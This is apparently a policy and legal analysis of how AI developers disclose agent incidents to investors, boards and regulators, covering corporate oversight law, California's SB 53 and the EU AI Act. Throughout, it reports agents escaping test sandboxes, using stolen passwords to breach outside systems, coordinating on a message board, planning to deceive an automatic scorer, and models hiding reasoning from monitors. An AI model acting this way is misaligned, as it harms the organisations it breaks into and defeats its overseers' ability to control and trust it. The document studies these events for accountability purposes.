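The statement includes actual incidents as well as warnings. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that four models had reached outside computer systems before their release, during cybersecurity tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password and gained administrator control of another organisation's system,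 where it could reach more credentials, change settings and look up one person's data.

Anthropic told investors that it had notified those involved and had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight or coordinated with one another. It suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused the training environments it considered riskier. Radar Digital does not give the dates of the incidents or the notices, so readers cannot tell from its account how long the affected organisations waited to be notified.

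Anthropic also warned that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter after the Google+ ruling, because warning only that safeguards *might* fail, when they already had, would have been a half-truth.

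Critics disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment problems mostly as prosaic. Yet the risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A filing can warn at length and still play down the most serious risks. Companies have a legal incentive to warn about everything, because a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told. The result is close to the flood of detail that the Supreme Court feared in 1976.

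Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Its new duties include filing quarterly and annual reports and Form 8-Ks, and complying with Regulation FD. Investors can also sue if the registration statement omitted a material fact that the rules required it to disclose, even if the omission made nothing else in it misleading. The protection for pure omissions in *Macquarie* does not cover that claim.

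These duties still would not clearly require Anthropic to announce another break-in like the one with the stored password. The system at risk belonged to someone else, so Item 1.05 might not apply, and the cost might not be material. Public ownership could even make Anthropic more guarded, because investors can now use any blog post about an incident as evidence that the company misled the market. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

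### Dangers that investors can ignore

Harm to outsiders counts toward materiality only as far as it affects the company's investors. Suppose an agent wipes the records of a small hospital, two patients die, and the developer expects to pay $30 million. If the developer is worth $2 trillion, that is 0.0015% of its value. A larger company can cause more harm before the direct cost matters to its shareholders. Publicity, a ban or lost customers could still make the deaths material, and in a prominent case they probably would. But those effects depend largely on whether anyone finds out, so investors have little reason to demand disclosure of an incident that is likely to stay secret.

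AT&T disclosed in a 2024 filing that call records for nearly all its mobile customers had been stolen. Such records can reveal whom a person phones and how often, but AT&T told investors that it did not expect the theft to have a material effect on its finances.

An event that hurts nobody can matter more to investors than one that causes harm. Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Radar Digital put that delay in its headline, ahead of the break-ins, and it may well have been the bigger news for investors. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could affect its business even if its own models were not responsible (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A rival's accident could therefore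 be material to Anthropic's shareholders even if a smaller accident at Anthropic would not be.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, covering harm to people who are not shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware, where it is incorporated, already requires a periodic statement on how it has served those people. Chakravorti's examples of what the prospectus omits include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan content moderators. The article doesn't connect either to Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence that the filing is incomplete. The proposal addresses the right audience, but a periodic statement would arrive far too late for a hospital that needs to know which records an agent has deleted.

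## What staff and boards need to know

A company cannot tell investors or anyone else about an incident that its leaders have not understood. In early July 2026, OpenAI's incident leaders still had not heard about the agents' message board.

### Responders, other staff and directors

Responders have to stop the agent, so they need raw technical detail within minutes, including which systems it has reached and whose passwords it holds. They also need to know about earlier incidents. The OpenAI responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June might have decided differently if they had known that another team had caught agents on the internet in May.

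Other staff rarely need the commands an agent typed, but they do need to know what made the failure likely. OpenAI's August report gives an example. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a problem had looked for another way to get the answer. The same thing had happened on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not access, and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. Anyone at OpenAI who writes tasks for agents could use that lesson without knowing which flaw the agents exploited or whose data they took.

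Staff also need enough information to judge their employer's public statements, because they may be the only people who can notice an omission. An employee who had seen the message board in May could tell that OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face omitted it.

Directors need to know how serious the incident is, what management has not yet found out, and which decisions are still open. Pages of logs would mostly waste their time, because they can't make the technical repairs. In the invented sandbox case, they would need to know that an agent had copied one firm's customer records, that nobody had checked whether other tests used the same gateway, and that management wanted to keep testing in the meantime. They could then order a halt. If management told them only that engineers had closed the gateway, they would have nothing to decide.

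### The duty to have a reporting system

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held since the 1996 Caremark case that directors must make a good-faith effort to stay informed. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling by the state's Court of Chancery, describes two ways to breach this duty. Directors breach it if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system", or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it.

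Shareholders enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. They seldom win, because they must show bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge in Caremark called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found the allegations against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, serious enough for the case to proceed, but it did not find them liable. Three people had died after a listeria outbreak in the company's plants. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports, but the minutes gave no sign that they had passed them on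 to the board, which had heard more favourable news instead. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central holding that a court may infer that a board did not act in good faith if it made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business.

Zurn applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX, also at an early stage, when a court assumes the shareholders' allegations are true. Boeing's main internal channel for safety complaints, the Safety Review Board, had no link to the directors. In 2018 a manager at the 737 factory wrote to a superior about being "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Some complaints like this reached senior management, but none reached the board. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the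 Indonesian crash a week after it happened. In a half-page email, he told them the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS.

The case settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead. The settlement also required a new board committee on aerospace safety.

### What the duty leaves out

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued the directors again. Zurn (2026) dismissed that suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August. By the time of the accident, the board was discussing safety at every meeting. The new committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and a reporting procedure was meant to inform directors of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The shareholders filled 95 pages with routine reports that they considered warnings, but the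 judge agreed with Boeing's lawyers that red flags lose their meaning if everything counts as one.

The ruling shows that the duty demands little of directors. They don't have to know everything, and their response to a warning doesn't have to work. Gross negligence is not enough to make them liable under Caremark. Ignoring a warning can make them liable only if it pointed clearly to lawbreaking or to a disaster like the one that followed.

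Boeing's workers removed four bolts from the door plug, failed to put them back and made no record of the removal. The board knew that the US aviation regulator had opened compliance actions against the company, but the shareholders could not show that the board knew any of these actions concerned removal records. A board can therefore meet its legal duty without learning the most important fact about a safety problem.

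The duty may be weaker still for AI developers. Delaware judges hold directors to a stricter standard on legal compliance than on business risk, where directors have wide discretion. The 2021 Boeing ruling also noted that outside regulators oversee aircraft safety. If no law required a particular sandbox, a court might treat a weakness in it as a business risk. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers looks more like a legal problem. New reporting laws would give directors more compliance to oversee.

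Because Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, its directors have a reason to ask about a hospital's deleted records even if the cost to shareholders is trivial. But Delaware law does not let the hospital sue them for failing to ask. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, and in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee instead belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Directors of a non-profit may be more willing to act on bad news that would hurt profits, but they still depend on the company to report it.

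### The 2023 forum breach

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, reporting that executives had told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. According to the Star's reprint of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), they made this choice because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and they believed the culprit was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

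According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024), OpenAI said that it had fixed the underlying flaw and that the breach had not affected any source-code repositories.

OpenAI staff learned of the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. Some were more worried than the executives, fearing that if one individual could get in, so could China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The directors might never have received this second opinion on the company's security if only the security team had known about the breach.

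OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while a spokesperson said that raising the security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

The executives decided to stay silent mostly on the basis of who had lost data. That is a sensible way to decide whether to notify customers, but it is a poor reason not to call the FBI, which might have been better able to check whether the hacker really was working alone.

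### What OpenAI's directors said they learned late

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had concluded that he was not "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

One of them, Helen Toner, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The second charge is more serious because a board can recover from hearing about a product late, but if it is misinformed about the safety checks, it doesn't know which questions to ask.

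Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the episode and found that concerns about product safety or security had not driven the decision to remove Altman. His reply addressed the old board's motives but not whether the directors had received accurate information, so it disputed Toner's account in general but left most of its details unanswered. Either way, the directors had depended heavily on one person for their knowledge of the company, the same weakness that the shareholders alleged at Boeing.

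### Escalation rules after the Hugging Face break-in

In its August report, OpenAI promises faster escalation. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

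That reverses the default of 27 June. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though catching a known incident in hindsight is easier than catching a new kind.

Other parts of the plan were still unfinished in August. OpenAI was developing a severity scale that would define which behaviour staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. A new protocol would set out who may pause tests, who arranges for affected outsiders to be told and who approves a restart. These rules could have helped OpenAI decide whether to restart its cybersecurity tests in early July.

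The plan is much vaguer about directors. It says the Safety and Security Committee provides independent oversight, but gives no threshold or deadline for telling the committee about an incident. The plan could easily adopt Boeing's 24-hour target.

Rival developers had published even less. In a comparison of AI companies' practices, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as of November 2025. Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, then required a senior officer to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy, but an agent can escape without anyone having breached it.

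OpenAI had said in the institute's survey that its response plans included "escalation thresholds and mechanisms". Those thresholds did not bring the message board to the attention of incident leaders the following summer, and outsiders could not have spotted the weakness because they could not read them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered the same survey more specifically, reporting a written threshold for emergencies, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. That is also only the company's word, but it is specific enough for a former employee or an auditor to check.

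### Staff fears about unreleased models

Employees can also know about a danger that their leaders underrate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier developers said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

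OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Axios's report, both companies discussed what they will do with their models, but neither addressed the complaint about executives or explained how a worried researcher's evidence would reach a director.

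Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the account is detailed enough that a board should ask its own staff about it instead of relying on the executives those staff are criticising.

Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which could make OpenAI's new alerts less reliable. However, OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in openly discussed their attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. Its monitors also examine actions, so they don't depend entirely on honest reasoning. But if newer models are better at concealment, employees who notice something odd will matter more.

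The companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they do, fewer outsiders would be able to notice dangerous behaviour, and they would find it harder to correct a company's failure to pass warnings up internally.

### How widely to share inside the company

The 2023 breach at OpenAI is a good argument for limiting access. The hacker never reached the systems where the company builds its models, but still learned about their design from a forum where employees discussed the technology. A detailed account of how an agent escaped would be just as useful to a thief. Employees can also leak information, although news of the breach took about 15 months to reach the public after the company-wide meeting.

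Lawyers are also cautious because courts can force companies to hand over internal messages. The Boeing manager's email about flying with family appeared in a published ruling. A company that fears this may encourage its engineers to phone instead of writing, which leaves no record for the next team that meets the same problem.

Written records can protect directors, though. After the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they could give to shareholders who demand company records. Shareholders in the second case obtained many such records, which helped defeat the claim by showing that the board had paid attention. Nelles, Traps and colleagues recommend clear escalation channels and records of how a company followed up in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. Their firm defended Boeing, but the ruling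 supports this advice. The protection is incomplete, since a federal lawsuit accusing Boeing of misleading investors was still pending in August 2026.

Secrecy harmed OpenAI and Boeing more than leaks are known to have. Warnings existed in both companies but did not reach the people with the power to act. Staff who never hear what became of a warning also have less reason to send another.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by sharing information about the hazard more widely than details of the method. Every team that runs agents could learn that impossible tasks lead agents to look for a way out, and that agents sharing a password can use it to exchange messages. Only the responders and the engineers making repairs would need the working attack or the stolen credentials. Someone should still have access to every full report, because the sightings in May, the alert in June and the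 crash in July may each have looked minor to the people who handled them.

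## What regulators must be told about AI incidents

As of December 2026, if an AI agent broke into another company's servers and copied private data, US laws written for AI would not clearly require its developer to report the incident to any American authority. The European Union's rules go further, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover such a break-in.

### Reporting duties in three states and the EU

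California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law written specifically for frontier AI. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*, those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and the law encourages but does not require reports about dangerous models trained below the threshold.

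The law's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

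*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will both take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both use essentially California's definition, so companies will have to report the same few incidents sooner. According to FPF, California had also considered a 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million.

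In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify a number of days, but Commitment 9 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines based on the type of harm. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

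Article 73 of the EU AI Act places a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its official starting date was 2 August 2026. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 therefore has little practical effect yet.

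| | California SB 53 | EU Article 55 with the Code of Practice | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
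| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Under the Code: dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, response, root cause, related near misses | First report may be incomplete; the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem |
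| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Same as for Article 55 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. California's Attorney General brings any case under the state's law. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's fines apply to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but does not face the same fine.

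The rules also differ in what they require after the initial report. In California, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. Signatories of the EU code promise to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in changed in four ways between July and August, so a regulator that received only an early report would have been wrong about when the incident began and how many organisations it affected.

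Article 73 prohibits a provider from altering the AI system before telling the authorities about an incident if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful because a developer's first instinct may be to retrain the model or rebuild the test, and either could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the two EU articles require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. OpenAI had documented its break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. If the incident had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, but the law would not have required it to tell Australia anything.

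### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

SB 53 defines four types of critical safety incident. The first column paraphrases the law's definitions, using the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Type of incident | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
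| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The damage was nowhere near that scale | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents planned to pass off cheated answers as genuine | Arguable |

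The agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded a developer's control. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", as the public broadcaster KQED reported. Under the statute, these are only ways in which a model might cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, so an autonomous cyberattack that does neither is not a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A quick reading of the law can suggest otherwise, because FPF's guide lists evading a developer's control and a cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention" as catastrophic risks in their own right.

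The case for reporting is strongest under the provision on deception, because that provision doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The agents' plan to fool the test's automatic scorer, which the developer was relying on, was deception. But the scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring", since it measures an agent's performance and does not restrain or supervise the agent. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls when they left the sandbox, though mainly by exploiting software flaws rather than by deception.

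The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. To qualify, the episode would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can reach the internet, share passwords and break into a well-known company plausibly show such an increase, but the law gives no way to measure it. The developer makes the first decision about whether an incident qualifies, and a lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably have advised either way.

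California concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This is probably mainly because the hack caused no injuries or enormous damage, which rules out three of the four types of incident. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The focus on physical injury produces odd results. An incident qualifies if a developer loses control of a model operating a robot arm and the arm breaks a technician's finger, but it may not qualify if an agent escapes and copies a million people's medical records.

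The definition of a critical safety incident could also make the state's annual summaries misleading. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first could be almost empty even though several developers' models broke into real organisations in 2026. A legislator who didn't know the definition might conclude from the report that there had been few serious incidents that year.

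The law also opens the reporting channel to the public, so Hugging Face, as an affected outsider, could have reported the break-in to the state directly. But the office must review reports from developers, whereas it only "may" review those from the public. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify, the office doesn't have to review the victim's account, even though that account is the obvious check on the developer's decision.

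*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 25 August that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI had still not told Australia about the Medicare break-in, which it could have done without any new law.

### Why EU coverage is disputed

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

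- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died or fell ill because of the Hugging Face break-in. The company's website is important to AI developers but hard to class with power stations and hospitals, and the disruption was not irreversible. Hugging Face lost time and money, which may not amount to serious harm to property.

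A better argument is based on fundamental rights, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The argument depends on what the agents copied. Hugging Face described a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If those datasets contained little or no personal data, the argument is weak.

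The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI could claim this exclusion for the internal prototype that took part in the break-in, since it never meant to release that model. The exclusion would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other main model.

The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so under the code its first report was due by 25 July. Signing the code is strong evidence of what OpenAI thought it should report, but a court would interpret the Act itself. The narrow reading seems to fit the Act's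 wording slightly better, but the Commission's reading better fits the purpose of Article 55, because a regulator that oversees powerful models needs to know when they attack someone.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. The investigation is therefore partly about the quality of a report that OpenAI may not have been legally required to make. If the office penalises an insufficient report, the next developer may send a better one, or may argue that it doesn't have to send one at all.

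The duty to report was already in force in July, but the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The office may have a stronger case over what OpenAI told it after that date than over anything the company failed to say in July.

### The White House's threats and promises

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out, according to Fischer and Presta. The Trump administration has tried three approaches to this gap since September 2026.

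On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply. The administration also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

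In October the administration turned to threats. Days after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission raised the prospect of legal action against AI companies over product safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The task force told developers that they were required to report and resolve security incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but did not specify the consequences. No statute backed this demand, so it depended more on companies' fear of the government than on any duty a court could enforce.

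At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. One of the task force's subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response.

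The third approach was to offer protection. On 12 November the task force discussed limiting the liability of companies that come forward. Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies it had in mind:

| Account | Origin | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 16 November | An official who asked not to be named | AI companies that report critical incidents |
| Reuters, 13 November | A statement from an administration spokesperson | Critical infrastructure providers that report vulnerabilities and attacks |
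| CSIS newsletter, relayed on 23 November | The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank | Companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks that report voluntarily and in good faith |

Eastland's Bloomberg article, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026), called the offer of legal protection a turnaround from the October threats. But Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) separates two discussions that Bloomberg combines. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is vice chair of the task force, discussed national standards for how AI developers would report safety incidents. The discussion of legal protection was about banks, energy companies and other operators that attackers might target. The CSIS summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) supports Reuters' account. It describes relief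 for the companies under attack and singles out infrastructure operators for stronger protection. The November offer was therefore mainly for victims of attacks, while developers were to get reporting standards.

By early December the plan had broadened. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the administration was preparing a presidential memorandum on a safe harbour for reports of cyber threats. The memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies so they could limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident in order to repair or prevent damage. It would include incidents that no law requires anyone to disclose. As described, the safe harbour is wide enough to cover both a power company that was attacked and a developer whose agent carried out the attack, as long as officials treat the agent's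 break-in as a security incident.

The protection would probably matter more to the power company than to the developer. Regulators can punish a utility or a bank for poor security, so a promise of leniency removes a real reason to stay silent. A developer has less to fear from federal authorities. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, it is unclear who is responsible. A developer has more reason to fear publicity, lost customers and private lawsuits, which leniency from federal agencies would not prevent.

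An official told Bloomberg that companies would still be responsible for dealing with the incident and preventing another. If the final wording makes the relief conditional on doing both, it will match the Federal Aviation Administration's terms for airlines.

The length of the protection is also unclear. In Eastland's account of the November meeting, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. In 정's account of the memorandum, agencies would have 12 months to produce their measures. If they took the full 12 months, a company might have to report an incident in early 2027 before knowing what protection it would get.

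### The law on sharing cyber threats, and Congress

The memorandum is meant to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lapsed for a time in 2025 and is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. EconoTimes reports that the current expiry date comes from Public Law 119-103, which took effect in September. The Act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing.

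The Act fits some AI incidents better than others. A developer that tells its rivals which software flaw its agents exploited is sharing the kind of technical detail the Act was written for. A cautious lawyer might doubt that a warning about a model's behaviour, such as agents looking for a way out when they get an impossible task, counts as a cyber threat indicator. If the Act lapses, companies could still share either kind of information, but with less legal certainty about the first.

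Federal agencies may also affect what developers report to California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require reports to California. If the task force's national standards met this test, the state could stop receiving incident reports directly from companies based there. But a developer that opted in and then broke the federal standard would be violating state law, so guidance that was otherwise voluntary would become enforceable against that developer.

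Congress has not settled what regulators must be told about AI incidents. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and on the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan many more AI bills.

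Regulators can be lenient with developers who report incidents even if the law also makes it easier for victims to sue. But the two policies would give a developer's lawyers conflicting incentives. Leniency would make it safer to send an agency a candid report, while easier lawsuits would increase the legal risk if a victim obtained a copy.

### Whether the recipients can use a report

A regulator has to keep a report secure, understand it and act on it. SB 53 deals best with keeping reports secure. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers separately summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and the office must restrict those summaries to staff who specifically need to know. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first "strongly consider"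 risks to trade secrets, public safety and security.

Short, plain reports are also safer, because they need not include anything that would help a hacker, but they may not give the regulator much useful information. The form has no questions about the cause, the affected organisations or the supplier of the test environment. The supplier was the link between the incidents at Irregular's four clients.

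Understanding a fuller report would take expertise that governments find hard to hire. The Office of Emergency Services is best known for coordinating the response to fires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with many contributors, concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It counts how to triage that information among the design choices that will shape the law for years. The contributors' later jobs show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the study, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while a member of the study's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

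The obvious federal body to interpret incident reports is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department division that tests AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, found it struggling. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

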